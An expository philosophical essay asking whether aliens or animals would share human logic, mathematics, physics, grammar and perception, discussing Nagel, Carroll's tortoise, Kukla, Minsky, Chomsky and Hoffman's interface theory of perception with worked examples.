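Shanahan wants to dispel the troubling thought, which he quotes from Nagel's article on bats, that there may be facts beyond the reach of human concepts. Nagel could answer with his Martians, who would be wrong to deny that we have experiences merely because they could make nothing of us. Shanahan might reply that their concept would apply to us once they had found a way to meet us. But we were surely conscious before they arrived. Nor does his argument carry over easily from consciousness to reasoning. If an entity built machines or solved problems, its successes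 would give us some evidence of how it reasoned, and it would no longer be completely inscrutable. (Shanahan concedes that the chart is philosophically problematic, and says that he uses it only for rhetorical purposes.)

### Criticising logic from outside

In *The Last Word* (1997), Nagel argues against the natural suspicion that if words depend on a way of life for their meaning, validity does too, and modus ponens is just something humans do. As the blog The Potato Philosopher (2019) summarises him, it is an accident of English that "and" means what it does, but this has no bearing on whether "P and Q" implies P. Nagel admits that it is puzzling how an accidental biological species could have access to universally valid methods of thought. He thinks people keep returning to subjectivism because they see no answer to this.

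We can sometimes discredit a belief by explaining where it came from, as when a man traces his distrust of dogs to a childhood bite. Nagel argues that this kind of criticism fails when applied to all human thought. Suppose a critic calls modus ponens a mere habit of our species. She argues that if natural selection gave us a rule because it was useful, then we have no reason to think the rule is valid elsewhere. She adds that natural selection gave us modus ponens because it was useful, and concludes that we have no reason to think it is valid elsewhere. But her argument is itself an instance of modus ponens, so she relies on the rule she is trying to discredit.

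The critic may object that Nagel begs the question by defending logic with more logic. Nagel answers that this objection assumes we can suspend judgment about the disputed claim while weighing the reasons for and against it. Nobody can do this when the claim is that reasoning is valid, because weighing reasons is reasoning. He contrasts this with reading tea leaves, which people can criticise without consulting any. According to *Reality Is for Real*, a review of the book in Christianity Today, he makes the same reply to evolutionary accounts of reason, arguing that we have grounds to believe such an account only if we already trust the reasoning behind it.

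The philosopher A. W. Moore is sympathetic to the spirit of Nagel's book but much less so to its arguments. In *One or Two Dogmas of Objectivism*, he calls the comparison with tea leaves unfair, because reading tea leaves is itself a way of reasoning, though a poor one. Someone who challenges one way of reasoning need not rely on it, since she may be able to use another. Moore suggests that even a convinced supporter of classical logic could discuss its standing using a rival logic. A critic of modus ponens might likewise restate her case without any "ifs". So Nagel's argument shows that she must use some logic, but not that she must use modus ponens.

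Moore also denies that a belief we cannot escape must be objective, in Nagel's sense of not being from any particular point of view. We cannot control our position in time, but "today is Friday" is still true only on Fridays. He thinks Nagel's arguments show at most that certain beliefs are unassailably true, not that they are objective. For the same reason, Moore rejects Nagel's quick refutation of the view that all beliefs are subjective. Nagel says this view is either objective, in which case it refutes itself, or subjective, in which case nobody has a reason to accept it. Moore replies that a subjective reason is still a reason.

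We know what "today is Friday" depends on, and we can say how it becomes false. A critic who claims that the validity of modus ponens depends on being human would likewise have to describe how the inference could fail for a nonhuman. For example, there would have to be a coast where the causeway is under water if the tide is in, the tide is in, and the causeway is dry. That is a contradiction regardless of who lives on the coast.

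It is easier to describe a creature that does not use the rule. Nagel seems to rule this out too, since he says that a language could not express thoughts at all unless modus ponens was valid in it. Moore points out that this blurs two cases. He agrees that a language could not contain the inference and have it be invalid, but he thinks a language could lack the concepts needed to make the inference. He even suspects that English lacks them, if modus ponens requires "if" to mean what it means in standard logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

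A creature might, for instance, navigate by a mental map that showed the causeway under water at high tide, without ever having a thought of the form "if P, then Q". Whether any animals do this is a question for experiments. The creature would not use modus ponens, but it would not be a counterexample to it. Moore says something similar about arithmetic. If humans had never had the rule that twice four is eight, the question of what twice four is would never have come up for us, but the answer would not have been some other number. Lorenz's imaginary being that cannot count is likewise not a counterexample to arithmetic.

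### The tortoise that would not draw the conclusion

A mind might also be able to state the rule and refuse to follow it. Lewis Carroll described one in 1895. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a tortoise accepts two premises:

(A) Any two things that both equal a third thing also equal one another.

(B) Two sides of this triangle both equal a third thing.

It then challenges Achilles to make it accept the conclusion:

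(Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The tortoise does not yet accept C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does. But it still does not accept Z, because it has not yet granted D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down D and the tortoise grants it, but then it needs E. Months later, Achilles is still writing, and by the tortoise's count they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

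Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* argues that people must grant modus ponens as a rule of inference before they can reach any conclusion. Adding the rule to the premises only makes the list of premises longer. To have the rule, a thinker must move from the premises to the conclusion, and agreeing to another sentence is no substitute. So nobody can argue a mind into reasoning if it will not reason. Achilles threatens that Logic will take the tortoise by the throat, but the threat doesn't make the tortoise accept the conclusion. The conclusion follows from the premises whether or not the tortoise draws it.

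The tortoise, however, uses modus ponens to justify its refusal. It reasons that if it has not granted the next conditional, it need not accept Z, that it has not granted that conditional, and that it therefore need not accept Z. This supports Nagel's claim that people who resist logic have to use it. A tortoise that never followed the rule might agree that if a dog is coming it should pull in its head, agree that a dog is coming, and leave its head out every time. An interpreter of Davidson's kind would eventually stop translating the tortoise's word as "if". We would then have no reason to say that it understood modus ponens and merely declined to use it.

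A mind may also have a good reason to reject a particular conclusion. McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, claims that the rule is not strictly valid. In one of McGee's examples, polls before the 1980 American presidential election put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe that if a Republican won, then if it was not Reagan it would be Anderson. They also had good reason to believe that a Republican would win. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe that, because Carter was in second place.

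The example depends on a premise that has one "if" inside another, so it casts no doubt on the inference about the causeway. Whether the example succeeds depends partly on what "if" means, which philosophers dispute. But an extraterrestrial that accepted our simple inferences and rejected the one about Anderson might be a better logician than we are. To find out, we would have to examine its reasons, as Nagel would insist, and we might then correct our own statement of the rule.

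Simon Blackburn's *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word* accepts Nagel's defence of elementary logic but not his larger conclusion. If a relativist calls a basic law of logic "just us", Blackburn asks for a better alternative, and says that the most basic certainties have none. But he denies that defeating the relativist shows our minds to be in harmony with a structure built into the world. Nagel writes as if it did, describing thinkers as "submitting to the order of reasons rather than creating it". Blackburn says that going from "P" to "it is true that P" and then to "it is really a fact that P" is like climbing a ladder that is lying flat. He also sees no reason why a natural explanation of human thinking should discredit it.

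On Blackburn's view, we can call the inference about the causeway valid on Mars without saying anything about the structure of the universe. We mean only that on Mars, too, the conclusion is true if the premises are. This can be so even if no Martian has thought of the inference.

Moore's most serious complaint is that Nagel never tests his argument on beliefs for which it ought to fail, such as beliefs about what is funny or what colour something is. Without that comparison, people could too easily use the argument to defend their prejudices as the last word. Moore thinks the difficulty is greatest in ethics. Even if nobody can avoid moral reasoning altogether, every particular form of it might still depend on someone's point of view.

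## Whether another intelligent species would share our mathematics and physics

Even if the inference about the causeway is valid on Mars, a Martian may never have drawn it, or may have no mathematics or physics that a human would recognise. People who design messages to the stars usually assume that the recipients will have some that we would recognise. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal invented Lincos, a language for such messages. He began it with elementary arithmetic and tried to build everything else on that, even social matters. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humans and distant civilisations would have science and mathematics in common because they live in the same universe. Nobody has yet found extraterrestrial life, so both sides have to argue from what people know about Earth, mathematics and computation.

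### One world, one science

Philosophers call Sagan's reasoning the "one world, one science" argument. *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), a blog post about a paper by the philosopher André Kukla, sets it out in steps:

1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere.
2. So human science and alien science will share at least some content.
3. This overlap gives the two sides enough common ground to start communicating.

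The word "content" in step 2 could mean the subjects a species studies, the results it reaches or the concepts it uses. Two species may both study the tides without reaching any of the same results. They may agree that the highest tides come around new and full moon, while one explains this by gravity and the other only keeps a calendar. Or both may have the concept of gravity, though only one has applied it to the sea. Even if they share a world, as step 1 says, they could still differ in any of these ways.

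Nicholas Rescher, the philosopher who named the argument, rejected it. In *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987), he describes science as a product of the interaction between nature and the investigator. Aliens would investigate the same world, but he expects their science to have different subjects, formulations and concepts. For example, a species living in dark water under kilometres of ice would have good reason to study currents but not stars. The senses matter too. Keaton (2017), in *Science is indeed special*, imagines creatures small enough to see single particles of light and feel single atoms. They perceive everything in sudden jumps, so they do not think of time as continuous. They might find quantum mechanics easier to understand than the smooth fall of a stone.

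Rescher goes further in *Extraterrestrial Science*, arguing that we must presume the science of remote aliens, like that of the remote future, is inaccessible to us now. The comparison with future science supports his opponents. Newton could not have followed a quantum mechanics textbook, but students now can because teachers take them through the intermediate steps. Alien science might likewise consist of concepts we could learn, even if very different senses and interests led to it.

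Kukla accepts step 1 and grants, for the sake of argument, that aliens would have concepts like ours. He still rejects step 2 because of what he calls the selection problem. Each species knows only some of the truths about nature, and different species may know different ones. Step 2 and the hypothesis that human and alien science hardly overlap can't both be true, so if step 2 is likely, that hypothesis must be unlikely. Kukla thinks we have no grounds for calling the hypothesis either likely or unlikely, and therefore none for calling step 2 likely.

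Some have replied that any advanced science would reach the few fundamental laws. Kukla answers that there may be a huge number of them, or none, and that humans may not have reached them either. The post agrees but offers a better reply. Human physics covers every scale from subatomic particles to galaxies, so humans have also studied whatever scale the aliens study. A theory that yields good predictions and working machines at that scale must have got something right about it. Some overlap in results is therefore likely, but the argument gives less support for shared concepts.

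Kukla also points out that intelligent beings need not have any science, since humans had none for most of their history. But Sagan was talking about beings that can exchange signals with us. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) also considers only aliens similar enough to us to build radio or laser transmitters, and infers that they must think enough like us for us to understand them.

Building a transmitter may take less science than that. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an extract from their book *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), the particle physicist Whiteson and the cartoonist Warner point out that smiths made good swords and brewers made beer long before anyone knew why their methods worked. They think understanding speeds technology up, but that aliens might still arrive in spaceships they could not explain. Radio is harder to develop without theory than swords are, because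 a smith can tell when a blade is blunt but nobody can see a radio wave. Heinrich Hertz looked for radio waves because James Clerk Maxwell's theory predicted them. Even so, when Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic in 1901, nobody could explain how it had followed the curve of the Earth.

Kukla also objects that communication does not require a shared science, because babies learn to talk without any prior topic in common with their parents. The post replies that babies and parents already have a great deal in common, since they have similar bodies and live in the same surroundings. We would probably share a little of this with aliens. Things fall on their planet too, and they presumably pull back from whatever injures them. That might be enough to start with, and each side could then teach the other what it had missed, since the selection problem concerns only what the two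 sides know when they meet.

### Minsky's counting machines

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, expected aliens to share our concepts of object, cause and goal, because every thinker has limited time, space and materials (*Communication with Alien Intelligence*, 1985). A scene with fifty features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A mind that took in every scene as an undivided whole would never see the same thing twice, so it could not learn from experience. A mind does better to divide scenes into objects that turn up again, look for causes and break hard problems into easier ones.

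Minsky based a second argument on an experiment with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite set of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow listed the simplest possible sets of rules and looked at what the first few thousand machines did. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most were soon repeating the same steps in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one longer. Minsky called these A-machines and took them to be a starting point for arithmetic. He thought any other way of counting would need a much more complicated machine, so a growing mind would find many A-machines before any other kind of counting machine.

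From this he drew what he called the sparseness principle: when relatively simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical. He noticed something similar when he tried to alter arithmetic. If you leave out the number 4 and say that 2 plus 2 is 5, you have to adjust all the other numbers, and in the end you have only renamed them. If you make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 is zero and 4 plus 5 is 3, which is no use for keeping track of sheep. (People do use a system like this to tell the time, since four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, but they also need ordinary numbers.)

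The experiment does not provide enough evidence for Minsky's conclusion. An A-machine can add one mark to a row of marks, but it cannot multiply or find a prime number. Turing machines also work with separate symbols, which suits counting. Lorenz's imaginary being, which feels quantity as tension, might discover quite different processes first. Evolution also does not produce brains in order of simplicity, because natural selection can only modify existing ones. Experiments on animals can help to show whether a sense of number has evolved more than once on Earth, but no life from another planet is available to test. Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He expected them to fail for complicated ideas, and perhaps for aliens so advanced that they no longer cared about survival or control of the physical world.

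If the sparseness principle holds beyond arithmetic, it also applies to Quine's "gavagai" problem. Minsky thinks two people are unlikely to mean different things by a word without ever noticing, because one meaning would probably be much more complicated and both people would have arrived at the simpler one. An alien would then probably mean "rabbit" and not "undetached rabbit part". But Minsky warns that introspection is a poor guide to what is simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to us, though it takes very complex machinery in the brain. The concept "rabbit" may also seem simple to us but be complex.

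### Two descriptions of a falling stone

A species that shared our arithmetic might still have a physics that looked nothing like ours. Suppose a stone drops from a 20-metre tower with no air resistance. A human physicist says that gravity pulls on the stone, making it gain speed at about 10 metres per second every second. After *t* seconds it has fallen 5*t*² metres. After one second it has fallen 5 metres and is 15 metres above the ground, and after two seconds it lands.

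The other species has no concept of force. Its physicists start with two events, the stone leaving the top of the tower and the stone landing two seconds later, and compare the possible ways of getting from one to the other. For each of these they calculate a quantity that human physicists call the action. At every moment they take the stone's energy of motion, subtract the energy it has because of its height, and add up the results over the whole two seconds. Their law is that the stone takes the path with the least action. Here are five candidates for a stone of one kilogram, each with a constant acceleration:

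| Height after one second | Action (joule-seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 m (falls at a steady speed) | −100 |
| 14 m | −132 |
| 15 m | −133.3 |
| 16 m | −132 |
| 20 m (rises first, then falls) | −100 |

Of all the paths between the two events, the one that puts the stone at 15 metres has the least action, which agrees with the human prediction. Physicists on Earth use both methods. Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life" (1998) is about aliens who find the least-action description more natural.

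Full translation is possible here because a mathematician can prove that the action is least exactly when the stone accelerates as the force law requires. Each side can therefore derive the other's law from its own. Matching predictions alone would not guarantee this. A third species might have an almanac that listed the position of every falling stone at every moment. Its predictions would be just as good, but nothing in it would correspond to force or action. Translating one theory into another requires matching their statements so that whatever follows from a statement in one also follows from its counterpart in the other.

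Even theories that can be translated in this way may lead to different questions. A human reading the alien textbook would want to know what pulls the stone down. If air slows the stone, the human can add another force, but the aliens have to extend their simple rule because it no longer works. But Richard Feynman used the action to formulate quantum mechanics in a new way in the 1940s, so the aliens might have found that formulation sooner than humans did.

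In *The Science Wars* (2023), an imaginary physicist claims that extraterrestrials will at least make the same predictions as we do. *The Science Wars* replies that this may well be true, but then there is no need to assume laws of objective reality. Whiteson (2026), in *Do aliens do physics?*, similarly suggests that physics may be a collection of useful frameworks with no single definitive description of reality. The two accounts of the stone do not settle whether there is a single description, because they can also be seen as one description in two notations.

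### Physics without numbers

Both accounts of the stone use numbers, but the American philosopher Hartry Field showed that a good deal of physics can be done without them. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), he rewrote Newton's theory of gravity in terms of relations between points in space and time. He states that one point lies between two others, or that the stretch between one pair of points is as long as the stretch between another pair, but never gives the height of a tower in metres. The falling stone can be described in the same way. If its position is marked at equal intervals of time, the stretch it covers in the second interval divides into three parts, each as long as the stretch it covers in the first. The word "three" is only shorthand here for one part, another part and yet another, with nothing left over.

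Field proved that if his axioms hold, one can label the points with numbers so that Newton's usual equations are true. Apart from choices such as the units and the starting point, there is only one way to do this. He also argued that adding mathematics to such a theory never produces new conclusions about physical things, though it makes the old ones much easier to reach. He was responding to Quine and Hilary Putnam, who argued that we should believe in numbers because science can't do without them. Some critics objected that Field's points are really mathematical objects, since there are as many of them as there are real numbers. The philosopher David Malament doubted that the method would work for quantum mechanics.

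Field's theorem makes it possible to translate statements about physical objects, such as stones, between a physics with numbers and a physics without them. But it would not help a human explain to a species without numbers that there are infinitely many primes. So a species could in principle share our mechanics and lack most of our mathematics. It is doubtful that any species would develop this way, because Field started from Newton's theory and worked backwards, and the proofs without numbers are so long that limits on time and memory would give aliens a strong reason to invent numbers.

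### Whether numbers depend on having a body

Field denies that numbers exist. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argue instead that people create mathematics from bodily experience, through metaphor. A child puts pebbles on a heap and takes them away, and later uses that experience to understand addition and subtraction. A heap doesn't help her understand negative numbers, but walking along a path does, because she can turn round and walk back past her starting point. On their view, even infinity is a metaphor, in which people imagine that an endless process has a final result. They say that people can know only the mathematics of human minds, and that belief in any other kind is a matter of faith.

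David Peterson, who created the Dothraki language for *Game of Thrones*, raised Lakoff's ideas at a workshop on messages to extraterrestrials, according to a comment on the linguistics blog post *METI linguistics* (2018). He discussed the worry that we could not communicate with a species that did not share our metaphors. But the metaphors behind arithmetic are hardly unique to humans, since any creature that moves around and handles objects could make heaps and retrace its steps.

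In *Earth Philosophy*, McGinn imagines a planet where everything is liquid or gas, including the scientists' brains. He expects their science to overlap with ours only in part, but says that the laws of arithmetic would hold there too. Even if children come to understand that seven and five make twelve by handling objects, as Lakoff and Núñez argue, it would not follow that the sum is true only where there are solid objects.

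At the other extreme, the physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) that the universe is itself a mathematical structure. He assumes that reality exists independently of human beings and that physicists could one day describe it completely. In *Shut up and calculate* (2007), he says that the things in such a description would have no properties except their relations to one another. Mathematicians call a set of things related in this way a structure, so Tegmark concludes that reality is a mathematical structure. But a complete description of something is not usually the thing itself. Most people who think that mathematical truths are independent of us do not claim that the universe is made of mathematics.

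Resolving this dispute would not settle whether aliens would share our mathematics. If mathematical truths are independent of every mind, there are infinitely many of them, and two species might have discovered different ones. If people made mathematics out of their experience of heaps and paths, aliens with similar experiences might have made much the same thing. Kukla thinks we should be agnostic about any overlap. According to the post, it is very hard to believe that neither species could learn any of the other's mathematics, given how many strange systems human mathematicians have already invented and understood.

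### A grammar for Martians

Noam Chomsky has changed his mind about whether aliens would have a language like ours. Universe Today's *Language in the Cosmos I* quotes a 1983 interview in which he said that an alien language would very probably violate the universal grammar humans are born with, so we would have to study it over generations, as scientists study physics. According to its publisher, Kukla's book *Extraterrestrials* uses Chomsky's theory to explain why humans will never be able to communicate with aliens. That conclusion is stronger than Chomsky's, since people do make progress in physics.

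In 2018, Chomsky and the linguists Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that aliens would probably have the same basic grammar as humans. In *Rethinking universality* (2020), Watumull and Chomsky explain why. They think the core of grammar is an operation called Merge, which takes two items, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y} without changing either. For example, Merge combines "the" and "stone" into {the, stone}, then adds "drop" to make {drop, {the, stone}}. Because each result can be combined again, sentences have no maximum length. Watumull and Chomsky say that Minsky's A-machines perform a form of Merge. They infer that evolution, searching among simple computations, would probably find Merge on other planets too.

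Universe Today compares this with the octopus's eye, which is much like ours although our common ancestor was probably too simple to have eyes. The laws of optics allow only one good design for a large animal with sharp sight. But biologists think eyes evolved more than forty times on Earth, whereas Chomsky himself holds that only humans have language of this kind. A single case can't show that different species tend to arrive at the same grammar.

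Other scholars are more cautious or disagree. Jeffrey Punske and Bridget Samuels, who spoke at the same symposium, expect aliens to combine small units of meaning into larger ones, but note that some linguists doubt that even all human languages have nouns and verbs. *The design features of extraterrestrial language* treats language as part of general cognition, which would make an alien language depend heavily on how its speakers' minds had developed. The philosopher Gonzalo Munévar argued at the symposium that creatures with different senses and brains would not even develop similar mathematics.

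Merge would also do little to help us understand what aliens meant. A linguist who knew exactly how "gavagai" combined with other words would still not know whether it meant "rabbit". According to Mental Floss' *Linguists Say We Might Be Able to Communicate With Aliens*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull thought grammar would probably cause less trouble than the channel aliens used, which might be nothing like speech.

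### An intelligence that does not recognise ours

*A geometric framework for interstellar discourse on fundamental physical structures* (2024) proposes sending the principles of physics as simple pictures, and acknowledges that this assumes aliens with something like sight. Any interstellar message also depends on its recipients recognizing it as a message, and even aliens who could see the pictures might not do so.

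*If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans* (Szocik and Abylkasymova, 2022) describes imagined aliens who are more intelligent than humans but take us for just another animal. These aliens would not recognise our buildings or equations as signs of intelligence. Szocik and Abylkasymova think human intelligence evolved to make up for our lack of natural weapons and defences. Aliens with other adaptations might not need intelligence for the same purposes, and so might not recognise it in us. Szocik and Abylkasymova compare this to how we see fish, though they admit the comparison is imperfect because a fish's brain really cannot do some things ours can.

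Their scenario is possible, but it fits badly with their assumption that the aliens have built spacecraft. To build them, the aliens would presumably have had to solve many new problems, and they could notice other creatures doing the same. Minsky suggests speed as the test. Coral animals build on a larger scale than the pyramids, but they can't turn to a new kind of problem. He estimates that evolution took a trillion bird-years to produce flight, while humans took only hundreds of person-years. Visitors who watched the Earth for two centuries would see one species go from sailing ships to spacecraft while its body hardly changed. They would miss this only if they didn't care how it happened. Whiteson and Warner think a desire to understand why things work is the most important thing we could share with aliens, and that we can't know whether they have it until we meet them.

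## Evidence from perception on whether the senses show the world or only what was useful

Rescher expected aliens to have a different science partly because they would have different senses. How much that matters depends on whether senses show the world or only what was useful. Most vision scientists assume that accurate senses help an animal survive, and that natural selection has therefore made human perception broadly accurate. The American cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that selection favours useful perceptions, which almost never match the world. If he is right, even the concept of an object, which Minsky expected aliens to share, may reflect only what our ancestors needed.

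### Icons on a desktop

Mark et al. (2010) compare the senses to a computer interface. The icon for a file may be blue and sit in the bottom left corner of the screen, but the file itself is not blue or in a corner. Icons are useful because they hide the circuits, which would only distract someone trying to write a letter. Mark et al. add that hiding most of the truth also saves an animal time and energy.

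*The interface theory of perception*, by Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, sets out the theory that grew from this comparison. In their view, an apple, its redness and the space around it are all parts of the desktop. Each species has its own desktop, much as each has its own Umwelt. But von Uexküll's tick responds to an acid that chemists can find on a dog, whereas Hoffman doubts that even space and time belong to the world itself.

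*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. One frog might perceive how salty each pool is. Another might perceive only whether a pool is good or bad, so fresh water and very salty water look the same to it. As long as the second frog uses this perception only to choose where to lay eggs, it does as well as the first.

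### What the theorem proves

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two ways an animal could choose between things it cannot identify with certainty. The animal has a fixed set of percepts and knows how probable each state of the world is, how likely each state is to cause each percept, and how much each state would benefit it.

An animal that uses the "Truth" strategy takes each percept, finds the single most probable state of the world behind it and looks up the payoff of that state. It then picks the percept with the best result. An animal that uses the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could lie behind a percept *x*, weighted by their probabilities:

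F(*x*) = Σ f(*w*) P(*w* | *x*)

Here f(*w*) is the payoff of state *w*, and P(*w* | *x*) is its probability given the percept. Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two percepts, which could be two smells:

| Food | Payoff | Probability given smell 1 | Probability given smell 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Second | 4 | 9/13 | 1/5 |
| Third | 3 | 3/13 | 3/5 |

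The Truth animal reasons that smell 1 probably comes from the second food, worth 4, and smell 2 from the third, worth 3. It therefore chooses smell 1, which yields 5 on average. The Fitness-only animal chooses smell 2, which yields 6.6 on average because there is a one in five chance that it comes from the best food.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose there are *n* percepts, and consider all possible payoffs and starting probabilities. The probability that Fitness-only will drive Truth to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). That is one third for four percepts and about 98 per cent for a hundred. (The count behind this formula in the 2017 preprint is odd, since for two percepts it gives the two strategies a probability of 2 of agreeing. If their choices were independent, the probability would be 1/*n*, which would make the theorem stronger.)

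However, the two animals have the same percepts. The Truth animal does worse because it ignores everything except its best guess, like someone who never insures a house because it probably won't burn down. The Fitness-only animal needs to know how probable each food is given each smell, which is knowledge about the world. Worden (2024), in *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, concludes that "fitness needs truth", because the fittest possible animal would choose as if it were using an equation much like Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence.

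The theorem's result also depends heavily on including "all possible payoffs". In most of these, the payoff varies at random from one state to the next, so that a pool might be ideal, a slightly saltier one deadly, and one slightly saltier still ideal again. Berke and colleagues point out that an animal in such a world would have no use for perceiving saltiness. Where similar pools have similar payoffs, the most probable state is often a good guide to the average payoff, so the two strategies should agree more often than the theorem suggests.

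### When one percept serves several purposes

The theorem leaves the percepts fixed, but Hoffman and his colleagues also ran simulations in which percepts evolved. Each animal began with a random rule for which quantities of a resource it saw as which colour. Animals that foraged well left more offspring, whose rules occasionally mutated. The researchers called percepts veridical, or accurate, if they preserved order, so that one colour always meant more of the resource than another. When the payoff was highest for an intermediate quantity, accurate percepts died out.

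A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a quantity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that an animal with two percepts must pick one of two patches. The payoff is 50 minus the quantity's distance from 50. A "low/high" animal can tell whether a patch is below or above 50, while a "near/far" animal can tell whether it is within 25 of 50. Low and high patches both yield 25 on average, so the low/high animal gains nothing by looking and averages 25. Near patches yield 37.5 on average and far ones 12.5. At least one of the two patches is near three times out of four, so the near/far animal averages ¾ × 37.5 + ¼ × 12.5 = 31.25.

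The result changes with the task:

| Payoff | Low/high earns | Near/far earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 minus the distance from 50 | 25 | 31.25 |
| The quantity itself | 62.5 | 50 |
| 80 minus the distance from 80 | 56.5 | 48 |

Near/far percepts are useful only when the payoff peaks near the middle. Low/high percepts work when it peaks towards either end, since the animal can choose low patches for one task and high patches for the other. If an animal has to perform all three tasks with the same two percepts, and the tasks come up equally often, it does better with low/high.

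Neither percept is false, since a patch that looks near 50 really is near 50. Each divides the possibilities into two equal halves and so carries one bit of information, but the animal learns a different fact from each. In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) checked every way of grouping four equally likely states of a tiny world. In one case, a percept with one bit of information allows perfect answers, while another with 1.5 bits allows only 75 per cent of answers to be correct. But adding distinctions to a percept without removing any never lowers the best score it allows, unless the extra distinctions carry a penalty.

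In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilt Hoffman's model using bananas that go from green to yellow to black. With four signals, the best order-preserving percept scored 0.48 and the best interface 0.67. The order-preserving animal did badly partly because it always had to choose the signal with the highest rank, so it preferred rotten black bananas to decent yellowish ones. An animal free to learn that a middle colour is best could avoid this mistake.

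Martínez's main objection is that the animals in Hoffman's model act on a single cue that contains everything they need to know. He describes another model, inspired by bark beetles, in which an animal has two possible responses, each best in a different context. The part of the animal that senses the cue cannot detect which context the animal is in, so it does best to signal the cue accurately to another part, which has more information and selects the response.

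Berke and colleagues directly tested the effect of several goals. Their simulated animals saw each of eleven quantities as red or green and could not change this during their lives, but they always knew the current payoffs and chose the colour with the better payoff. A thousand animals made a hundred choices per generation for 1,500 generations. With one set of payoffs, the most common final percept was accurate in 8 per cent of runs. With five sets it was accurate in 12 per cent, with 200 in more than half, and with 2,000 in 97 per cent. Many of these randomly generated sets were similar. With just two sets that differed greatly, the most common final percept was accurate in every run.

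This reply assumes that what an animal sees does not change with what it wants. There is some evidence for this in humans, who still see the lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion as unequal after measuring them, but psychologists disagree about how far the assumption holds. Berke and colleagues also accept that an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks could use a separate interface for each task. A dung beetle may have only one use for its ball of dung, so Hoffman could be right about dung beetles.

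*Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* (Angelucci et al.) reports that a changing environment similarly makes at least partly accurate perception more successful.

Berke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that humans perceive the world as it is, because the accurate animals in their simulations could tell only whether there was a little or a lot of something. Edelman (2014) draws a more modest conclusion in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, arguing that perception can be truthful about relations even if percepts do not resemble objects. The London Underground map, for example, gets the distances between stations wrong but their order right. The simulations support this kind of accuracy for animals with varied goals. They cannot show whether space is real, because the programmers built quantities with a definite order into the simulated world.

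### Whether the argument undermines its own evidence

Hoffman uses the theory of evolution to argue that the senses hide reality, but biologists developed that theory by looking at finches and fossils. The Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* applies Hoffman's conclusion to biology too, and describes neurons as icons in the human interface. By the same reasoning, fossils would seem to be icons as well.

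Bagwell (2023) argues in *Debunking interface theory* that this makes Hoffman's argument self-defeating. Another critic objected that if the theory were true, nobody could know it. Hoffman and his coauthors replied that no scientific theory can be proven. That reply misses the point, because most theories, though unproven, do not give us a reason to distrust the evidence for them.

A better defence treats the argument as a conditional. In its abstract, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* assumes that perception involves inference to states of the objective world, and derives its result from that assumption. Someone can assume a view in order to refute it, without believing it. This also puts Hoffman in a better position than Nagel's critic of modus ponens, who had to use the rule she was attacking. Anyone can check the theorem's algebra without relying on claims about animals.

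But a refutation of this kind shows only that some assumptions cannot all be true, not which of them to give up. One could still hold that perception is accurate and reject the assumption that payoffs vary at random, or that a truthful animal must ignore all but the most probable state. The algebra also does not show that any animal evolved as the model describes. Hoffman's defenders may appeal to universal Darwinism, an abstract theory that applies to anything that varies, reproduces and undergoes selection, whether or not genes exist. Bagwell argues that this appeal leads to a fatal dilemma. *Perception, Evolution, and the Explanatory Scope of Scientific Theories* (2024), which addresses Bagwell's objection, restates the thesis even more strongly, giving a probability of zero that selection has shaped any perceptual system to represent the world's true structure. Applying such a result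 to real eyes requires facts about real animals.

### Bees and mantis shrimps

Biologists have good evidence about how some animals' eyes differ from ours. In 1914, the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch reported training honeybees to find sugar water on a blue card among grey cards of many shades. The bees still flew to the blue card when it held no food, whereas a colour-blind bee would have confused it with one of the greys. Bees failed the same test with red, which they confused with dark grey.

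Later researchers trained bees on ultraviolet light and recorded electrical signals from single cells in their eyes. Honeybees have three kinds of colour receptor, as most people do, but theirs are most sensitive at wavelengths of about 340 (ultraviolet), 440 and 540 nanometres, compared with about 420, 530 and 560 for ours. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) notes that bees with human eyes would have great difficulty finding food.

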